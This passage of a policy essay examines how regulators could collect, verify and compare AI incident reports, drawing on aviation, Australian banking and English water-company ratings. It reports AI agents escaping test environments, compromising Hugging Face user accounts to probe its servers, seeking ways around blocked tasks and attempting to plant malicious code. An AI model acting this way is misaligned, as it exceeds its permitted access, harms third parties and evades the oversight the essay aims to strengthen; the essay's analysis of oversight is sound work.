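The White House has tried both pressure and legal relief to encourage incident reporting. In October 2026 its Super Intelligence Force called reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no sanction for ignoring it. In November the force turned to legal relief, and accounts differ on who would benefit. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report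 serious security incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* likewise describes options for encouraging banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure operators to report incidents.

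If Geller is right, the relief would help a company in Hugging Face's position but not one in OpenAI's. It could still improve the data on developers. Victims have their own reasons to keep quiet about a break-in, and if the relief led more of them to report, their reports could be used to check the developers'.

The closest AI equivalent of ASRS would be a channel for individual employees. It would have let a member of the OpenAI team that saw agents reach the internet in May tell an outside body without waiting for the company to decide whether the event was reportable. California's law protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the news site CalMatters, so an engineer who only maintains the test servers may not qualify. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve than in aviation, because perhaps only four people know that a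 particular agent escaped, whereas hundreds of pilots might have misread the same instruction.

### Who gets to read the reports

California does not release incident reports in response to public-records requests, according to CalMatters. The best defence of this rule is that public reports would rarely be as frank as confidential ones. Lawyers would probably remove anything useful, and engineers might stop writing things down. Publication can also be dangerous, because a full account of how agents broke out of a test could help someone who wants their own agents to do the same.

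The argument that sharing information is dangerous is stronger for some incidents than for others. Wei and Heim note that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks, whereas sharing safety hazards is critical to learning. Engineers can often patch a vulnerability, after which there is less reason to keep it secret. A model's tendency to look for ways around a blocked task is harder to fix, so other developers need to hear about it early.

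Critics of secrecy object that it stops outsiders from testing a company's account, and the Hugging Face case is a good example. OpenAI published its report on the breach in August. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send strangely formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, apparently to look for a way in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI had already disclosed the theft of one user's credential, but that researchers thought the probing went beyond what its report described. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and that its review was continuing. If OpenAI's August report had gone only to a state office, outsiders could not have compared it with the traces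 the agents left.

Secrecy can also protect the regulator. Wei and Heim point out that regulators may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on them. An office that failed to act on a warning would have the same reason to want it kept secret.

ASRS keeps secret who made a mistake but publishes what happened. California's law keeps both from the public, apart from whatever the state includes in its anonymised annual summary. Copying the aviation approach would be difficult because there are so few AI developers that a published account of an incident could reveal which one was involved.

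Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found few details of how they use this agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether it spreads lessons quickly.

A workable compromise for AI might be to publish the type of event, the harm, the recorded causes and the fix after a fixed delay, and to keep the full narrative confidential for longer. The law could stop plaintiffs from using the narrative as evidence but let them obtain the underlying logs and messages. If those records were protected too, a company could shield any embarrassing fact by putting it in a report.

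### Ways to check a self-report

The more a regime relies on confidential reports, the more checking officials have to do themselves. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the government would not just wait for companies to say they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. Companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These auditors may improve the companies' controls, but a regulator would still need its own way to check incident reports.

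An auditor should check a firm's incident register against other records in both directions. Comparing entries from the register with the logs tests whether the recorded facts are right, but it can't reveal a missing incident. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from records made for other purposes, such as monitoring alerts and messages to on-call engineers, and look for each event in the register. If a developer leaves out one event in ten, an auditor who traces 30 randomly chosen events has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one omission. The alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June would have been an obvious event to trace.

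Consumer complaints are a useful comparison for self-reports because the firm doesn't write them. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), which used complaints to measure the effects of US states' data breach laws. Where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because the duty deterred careless security. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

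A company can't lower these figures by filing fewer reports, so they are better evidence than its own count. But Kesari's results concern the effect of the laws and can't show which companies didn't report. To find them, a regulator would have to match individual events on two lists, as researchers did with injured workers in Michigan.

A regulator that relied on complaints sent to its own office would miss most complaints. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer and 10 per cent to a government agency. For AI, the equivalent of the retailer is often a company that has built somebody else's model into its own product. The regulator should therefore collect complaints from those companies as well as from developers.

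It could also ask a random sample of people or businesses whether an AI system had harmed them. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, compare a survey of aviation safety with the National Crime Victimization Survey, which covers crimes whether or not the victims told the police. A survey of website operators could find intrusions that nobody reported. Many operators wouldn't know whether an AI agent was responsible, and the survey would miss any intrusion they hadn't noticed.

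Inspecting a developer's logs avoids that problem, because the victim doesn't have to notice anything. Inspectors should choose which agent runs to read, or the company could steer them towards the uneventful ones. They could work on the company's premises to protect customers' data and trade secrets. They should also compare the incident report with what staff wrote to one another at the time, since even an accurate report can leave out that somebody raised the alarm.

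Serious incidents justify an independent investigation. GovAI recommends requiring one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, but the EU's rules do not. The outsiders OpenAI let in after the Hugging Face breach did not cover the May warnings, but an investigator with legal powers could have followed the evidence back to them.

The main disagreement is over what other powers such an investigator should have. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes an agency that could run the model, examine some of its internal workings and obtain relevant documents. It could then require every relevant developer to make the changes it thought necessary, which would spread a fix much faster than persuasion. But a company is likely to be more guarded with an investigator who can order it to rebuild its security.

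The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has no regulatory authority. Wei and Heim think companies cooperate with it partly for this reason and partly because they may get to see information about the incident. A similar body for AI incidents could publish its findings and leave a separate regulator to enforce the fixes. This would be slower but would probably produce franker answers.

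### Incidents that no victim can detect

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* describes days of speculation about an "external AI agent" between Hugging Face's alert and OpenAI's admission. As a technology company, Hugging Face had staff who could recognise an intrusion, but many victims will be less able to do so.

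In Anthropic's two cases, the State Department and the Philadelphia police learned what had happened from the developer. GovAI also mentions agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. If such an attempt succeeded, the software's users might not notice for years.

Incidents that victims reveal are therefore skewed towards noisy events and alert victims. Regulators who judged developers by these incidents would learn very little about agents that hide their activity, or about escapes that never leave the company's own network.

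Penalties for silence are also weakest here. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of exposure is only 2 per cent. Even if a confidential report costs $2 million, the penalty would have to exceed $95 million before reporting was cheaper. If log inspections raised the chance to 10 per cent, a penalty of just over $15 million would be enough. Inspections are probably more realistic than much larger penalties, given that California's maximum is $1 million.

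Reporting incentives don't help when the developer hasn't noticed the incident. A penalty that applies only to incidents the developer knows about may discourage it from looking. A regulator would need to require regular searches of agent logs and penalise a failure to search, even if there was nothing to find.

When people run models on their own computers, there may be no developer logs to search. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Most evidence of such an attack would be on the infected machines, so investigators would depend on the machines' owners to notice the attack and report it.

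## How regulators compare firms

A regulator that has reports from several firms can compare the firms, a practice known as benchmarking. It can send each firm a private assessment, publish industry totals without naming firms, or publish a league table that names each firm. The choice affects the data, because a firm that looks bad for reporting its failures has a reason to report fewer next time.

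### Private feedback

The Banking Code Compliance Committee said it would use the first data under the 2025 code to give banks targeted feedback. Such feedback lets a monitor ask a bank about figures that look wrong. When its predecessor, the CCMC, asked about gaps in the 2017–18 statements, one bank replied that its breaches were too minor to report. Another admitted that breaches had probably occurred but couldn't explain why its statement left them out. The CCMC called such answers unacceptable and began investigating the banks whose reporting worried it.

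Feedback from Australia's Banking Code Compliance Committee (BCCC) may have improved banks' breach reporting somewhat. Reported breaches rose in the second half of 2019, and the BCCC attributed most of the rise to improved reporting by two banks, according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Banking Code monitoring body calls for further improvements in breach reporting*. The BCCC also thought some banks were acting on its feedback. But it was judging its own work, and a new code that had just taken effect could also have contributed to the rise.

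Mutual banks and credit unions have had closer attention. The body that monitors their code of practice sent them individual benchmark reports, according to the *Annual Review 2022–23* of AFCA, which handles customers' complaints about financial firms. In 2021 the monitoring body also discussed the data with all 56 institutions, according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia.

Private feedback rewards a bank for being able to explain its figures. But a frank bank that learns it reports twice as many breaches as its peers may conclude that it reports too many. Customers don't see the feedback, so they can't put pressure on a bank that ignores it.

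In its *BCCC submission* to an ASIC consultation, the Banking Code Compliance Committee supported publishing data on each firm and said it was discussing named breach reports with the banks. The banks had already backed a naming regime in the Australian Banking Association's *ABA responds to the Independent Banking Code Compliance Committee Report* (2022).

### Totals without names

After consulting on what its dashboard should show, ASIC chose not to name firms. It told Professional Planner, a trade publication for financial advisers, that it had recognised concerns about the "maturity" of the reporting regime, particularly after its rules changed in mid-2025. The Financial Advice Association Australia had warned that competitors could use the figures in their marketing. The stockbrokers' association thought ASIC had no legal power to shame firms by naming them, and the Financial Services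 Council argued that named data could lead firms to report less.

Professional Planner suggested that ASIC had missed an opportunity. Readers of the dashboard can't tell, for example, whether the two reported frauds in financial advice happened at one firm or two. A consumer told ASIC that if the data named firms, they would use it to help choose one.

The risk of under-reporting is the industry's best argument against publishing each firm's raw totals. ASIC warns that a large number of reports may reflect a strong compliance system, so a ranking by number of reports could put some of the most diligent firms at the bottom. The risk is a weaker reason to withhold how long each firm took to compensate its customers, because filing fewer reports would not necessarily improve that figure.

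Publishing totals without naming firms neither rewards nor punishes any particular firm. A firm can compare itself with the industry figure, but the comparison may mislead because large firms file many more reports than small ones. In 2025–26, the 41 reporting licensees with revenue of at least A$1 billion filed an average of 88 reports each, while the 935 with revenue below A$50 million averaged fewer than three.

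Even when names are withheld from the public, firms have an incentive to manage how many breaches they report, because ASIC still knows who filed. Professional Planner gives a hearsay account of an overheard conversation in which heads of firms discussed "gaming" the system by reporting enough breaches to look diligent but not enough to attract attention.

### A league table of water companies

England's Environment Agency has rated the country's water and sewerage companies by name since 2011. With nine companies, the group is closer in size to the AI industry than Australian finance is. The agency marks each company red, amber or green on several measures and combines the marks into a rating of up to four stars. The companies earned 16 of a possible 36 stars for 2025, down from 19 the year before, according to the Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry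 performance*.

A one-star rating automatically blocks bonuses for water company executives, as does a single pollution incident in the most serious category, according to the Environment Agency's *Environment Secretary commits to take further action against water bosses over pollution*. Four companies got one star for 2025.

Three of the measures concern pollution incidents. The thresholds below come from the Environment Agency's *Water and sewerage companies in England* (2024).

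| Measure | Green for 2025 | What it rewards | How a company could score better without polluting less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage pollution incidents per 10,000 km of sewer | 19 or fewer | Fewer recorded incidents | Report less, or argue that an incident had no impact |
| Serious incidents | None, or at most one for the four largest companies | Fewer incidents classed as serious | Report late, when the evidence has washed away |
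| Share of incidents the company reported itself | At least 80%, and at least 90% for treatment works and pumping stations | Reporting an incident before anyone else does | Report many trivial incidents |

The third measure is the most useful one for AI. An incident counts as self-reported only if the company tells the agency before a member of the public or another third party does. A company that keeps quiet about a spill therefore risks a lower score if an angler reports it first. Northumbrian Water's *Our environmental performance* advertises the company's strong result on this measure, so a firm can gain good publicity by reporting its own failures.

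Water companies in England reported 85 per cent of their pollution incidents themselves in 2024, up from 66 per cent in 2011, according to the Environment Agency's *Water and sewerage companies in England* (2025). For serious incidents, the share was only 63 per cent, down from 74 per cent in 2023. Companies reported 92 per cent of incidents at treatment works and pumping stations, which usually have staff or alarms, but 73 per cent of those at foul sewers, so the measure partly reflects how much of its network a company can monitor.

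Reporting an incident that nobody else would have noticed improves the share of incidents a company reports itself but worsens its total. Suppose a company reports 80 incidents and other people report 20. If it also reports 50 small spills that nobody else would have noticed, its share rises from 80 to 87 per cent, but its total rises from 100 to 150. A company rated on both measures has less to gain from either hiding spills or sending the agency large numbers of minor reports.

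The Environment Agency will not rate water companies on their total incidents for 2026 or 2027, because monitoring is improving and the agency is changing how it assesses incidents, according to its *Definitions of the live EPA metrics* (2025). It will still rate the share of incidents that companies report themselves, and has raised the threshold for a green rating to 86 per cent for 2026. For those two years, a company can report even the smallest incidents without hurting its rating. The agency seems content with this, since it now requires companies to report all water pollution, however small. An AI regulator could also pause ratings of total incidents whenever developers start using much better monitoring, so that those that find more incidents aren't ranked lower.

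There is some evidence of gaming, but it is inconclusive. Water companies could previously keep a minor incident out of the count by claiming it had no impact. The Environment Agency's *Revamped ratings to drive better water company performance* ends this for any pollution that enters a waterway.

The classification of serious incidents is more disputed. LBC's *Environment Agency accused of 'lip-service' on sewage crisis* reports that in 2025 the agency received 2,002 reports of potentially serious incidents and eventually classed 78 as serious. It downgraded 1,449 without visiting the site, compared with 12 in 2016. Robert Forrester, a former employee who obtained the figures, partly blames companies for reporting so late that the evidence is gone before officers can arrive. Campaigners put the average delay at about 25 hours. The agency replies that its first assessments tend to overstate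 the severity of incidents.

These figures don't show that companies delay on purpose. But a company benefits when the agency downgrades an incident, and a report that arrives a day late can still count as self-reported if nobody else has called. In *Reforming the water sector* (November 2026), MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee asked for "sufficient verification" of data from water companies.

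Ratings from different years are also hard to compare. Anglian Water had three stars in 2011 and two in 2025, according to the Environment Agency's *Anglian Water EPA data report 2025* (2026), but the limit for a green mark on total incidents had tightened from 50 per 10,000 km to 19. The agency has therefore rescored earlier years under its 2024 rules. On that basis, the industry's performance improved somewhat up to 2023 and then declined.

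### Exposure

A company's incident total depends on its volume of activity as well as its performance. Dividing the total by exposure, the amount of activity in which incidents could have occurred, gives an incident rate.

Thames Water had the most pollution incidents in 2024, with 523, but it also has the longest sewer network, at about 109,000 km. Not all of those incidents came from its sewers, but even if they had, its rate would have been 48 per 10,000 km. South West Water, with about 25,000 km of sewer, had a rate of 108.

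Sewer length works well as a denominator because a company can't change it much to improve its score, and because the Environment Agency has agreed the figures with the industry's economic regulator. But for serious incidents, the agency uses the raw number. From 2026, a company of any size gets a red mark if it has two serious incidents in a year. If every company averaged one serious incident a year per 50,000 km of sewer, Thames would have a 64 per cent chance of a red mark and South West a 9 per cent chance. The raw number makes sense as a target because the agency expects no serious incidents by 2030, but it is a poor way to compare how well companies are run.

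AI developers have no equivalent of sewer length, which regulators can use to compare water companies of different sizes. Regulators could instead count incidents per user, per token (a piece of text that a model reads or writes), per hour of work by agents, or per evaluation run. Any of these rates can mislead when one developer runs riskier tests than its peers.

Two hypothetical developers, C and D, are equally careful. Each has one control incident per 100,000 agent hours of ordinary work and one per 10,000 hours of hacking tests. Both run agents for a million hours a year, but C spends 400,000 of those hours on hacking tests and D spends only 100,000, so C has 46 incidents a year and D has 19. The hacking tests are their only evaluations, and each run lasts two hours. All these figures are invented, as are the numbers of users and tokens.

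| Denominator | Developer C | Developer D | C's rate compared with D's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 million | 100 million | 12 times as high |
| Tokens | 40 trillion | 100 trillion | 6 times as high |
| Agent hours | 1 million | 1 million | 2.4 times as high |
| Evaluation runs | 200,000 | 50,000 | 40% lower |
| Hours of ordinary work, counting only incidents in that work | 600,000 | 900,000 | The same |
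| Hours of hacking tests, counting only incidents in those tests | 400,000 | 100,000 | The same |

Firm C looks anywhere from twelve times worse than Firm D to 40 per cent better, depending on the denominator. Only the last two rows give the right answer, because they use comparable figures for both firms.

The number of users is the worst denominator for an incident rate, since the best-known incidents of 2026 happened in tests that involved no users. Tokens and agent hours are more relevant, but a developer could lower its rate by running thousands of agents on harmless tasks. Agent hours also make slow models look safer, because they do less in an hour. Evaluation runs vary too much to be a unit, because one may involve a single agent for a minute and another hundreds of agents for a week.

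The best starting point would be to compare incidents per agent hour, calculated separately for each level of risk. The risk level should depend on facts an inspector can check, such as whether the agents could reach the live internet and whether the developer had switched off safeguards. Otherwise a developer could label ordinary work as dangerous to lower its incident rate for dangerous work. A regulator that ignored risk would penalise the developers that test their models hardest, and they might respond by testing less.

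### Three incidents and eight

Splitting the data by risk leaves fewer incidents in each group, and small counts vary a lot by chance. If two developers with equal exposure report 3 and 8 incidents in a year, the second looks almost three times as bad, but the difference could be due to chance.

If both had the same underlying rate, each of the 11 incidents would be equally likely to have come from either developer, like 11 tosses of a coin. A two-sided exact test gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 8:

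*p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165) ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.23*

If two developers are equally safe, each incident is equally likely to occur at either one. Eleven incidents can be divided between them in 2,048 ways. The first developer has three or fewer in 232 of these, and the second has three or fewer in another 232. They would therefore show a split of eight to three or wider almost a quarter of the time.

The result doesn't show that the developers are equally safe, either. With 95 per cent confidence, the second developer's true rate is between 0.6 and 16 times the first's. If each continued at its current pace for three years, reaching 9 and 24 incidents, p would fall to about 0.01 and the regulator would have good evidence of a difference.

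A league table makes this problem worse because some firm always comes last. If five equally safe developers averaged five incidents a year each, the best and worst would typically differ by about five incidents, for example 3 and 8. This calculation assumes that incidents are independent, but one badly configured test can produce 20 visa applications, so real counts will vary even more.

For example, serious incidents at the water company Dŵr Cymru Welsh Water rose from 6 in 2024 to 9 in 2025, the highest number recorded under the current framework, according to Nation.Cymru's *Data shows mixed picture for water company environmental performance*. The Welsh regulator had good reason to object to nine serious incidents, but a change as large as the one from 2024 to 2025 would arise by chance about 60 per cent of the time if nothing had got worse.

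Hafren Dyfrdwy, a much smaller Welsh company, had only three pollution incidents in 2025, its fewest since 2015. But it has just 495 km of sewer, so if all three incidents came from its sewers, its rate was 61 per 10,000 km, far above the 35 at which the English agency gave a red mark for that year. It failed to report one of the three itself, so its self-reported share was 67 per cent. The regulator sensibly gives the company no star rating and publishes an assessment of its performance instead. Most AI developers will probably have similarly few incidents, at least serious ones, and an AI regulator could treat them the same way.

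### Anonymity among a few firms

Leaving out firms' names prevents unfair comparisons only if there are enough reports that readers can't tell which firm filed which. If only one report matches the filters a reader sets on ASIC's dashboard, the reader can see how many customers the failure affected, what it cost them and what caused it. Anyone who remembers a news story about the failure could then identify the firm.

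This is why ASIC left 136 reports, filed by 76 licensees, out of its 2024–25 dashboard. Where customers were affected, the average was 51,362 per report. ASIC first said it might include the reports in later years, but in October 2026 it was still excluding them and said it would publish nothing further about them.

ASIC gets enough reports that it can leave out groups with very few. Suppose a state office had only ten AI incidents and sorted them into 32 groups, using the four parts of the legal definition, the four quarters of the year and whether the incident involved internal use. If the incidents fell into the groups at random, seven or eight of the ten would, on average, be alone in their group. Under ASIC's rule, the office could publish very little of that table.

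Totals can also identify firms. If the office announced that two developers had reported 11 incidents between them, the developer that had reported 3 would know that its competitor had reported 8. Publishing a total along with all but one of its parts lets any reader calculate the missing part.

The office could combine several years of figures, use broad bands such as "fewer than five", or delay publication. Each option makes developers harder to identify but also makes the figures less useful. The office should not promise developers anonymity, because there are so few of them that competitors can work out which is which. It could publish incident totals only in broad bands and name developers on other measures that are fairer to compare.

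### What to compare first

Regulators could use four measures to compare developers before incident totals are ready for that purpose. These measures describe how a developer handles its incidents, so they don't require a measure of exposure. They have to cover near misses and minor incidents as well as serious ones to include enough cases.

The first is time to detection, which ASIC already publishes for financial firms as the time from the first instance of a breach to its discovery. It would reward good monitoring, and Anthropic's 72 days for the false police tip would have looked poor. But the average covers only detected incidents, so a developer that finds a year-old incident in its old logs makes its own figure worse and could have avoided this by not searching. A developer could also shorten its reported time by dating an incident from the first alert instead of the agent's first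 action.

An outside auditor could avoid both problems by planting the same 50 harmless events in each developer's logs and checking how many the staff found within a week. Every developer would then have the same exposure, and the auditor would know what there was to find. If one developer found 45 and another 35, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p is about 0.02). The test would fail if developers could recognise the planted events, because they could then search for only those.

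The share of incidents that a developer finds internally would work like England's self-reporting measure for pollution, but it is easier to inflate for AI. People can see dead fish in a river, but the victim of an AI agent may notice nothing, so a developer could score close to 100 per cent because nobody outside was able to find its incidents. It could also raise its score by logging hundreds of trivial incidents. A regulator should at least publish a separate figure for serious incidents, because England's overall share was 85 per cent but the share for serious incidents was much lower.

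A regulator could also publish the share of each developer's incidents that have a completed cause analysis. It should count only incidents that are at least, say, 90 days old, so that a developer isn't penalized for investigations it has just begun. This is probably the easiest measure to introduce and the easiest to game, because a shallow analysis also counts as complete. The regulator would have to read a sample of the analyses and reject any that covered only the model.

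Recurrence after a fix comes closest to measuring whether a developer learns from its failures, but it takes the longest to measure. A developer could improve its score by describing the second failure as a new problem, or by waiting to declare the fix complete until the failure has come back. The regulator should decide for itself what counts as a repeat, and set a deadline after which it treats every fix as complete. There will also be few cases at first. If failures came back after one of five fixes at one developer and three of five at another, chance could easily explain the difference, so a regulator would learn more from reading about the four repeat failures than from ranking the two companies.
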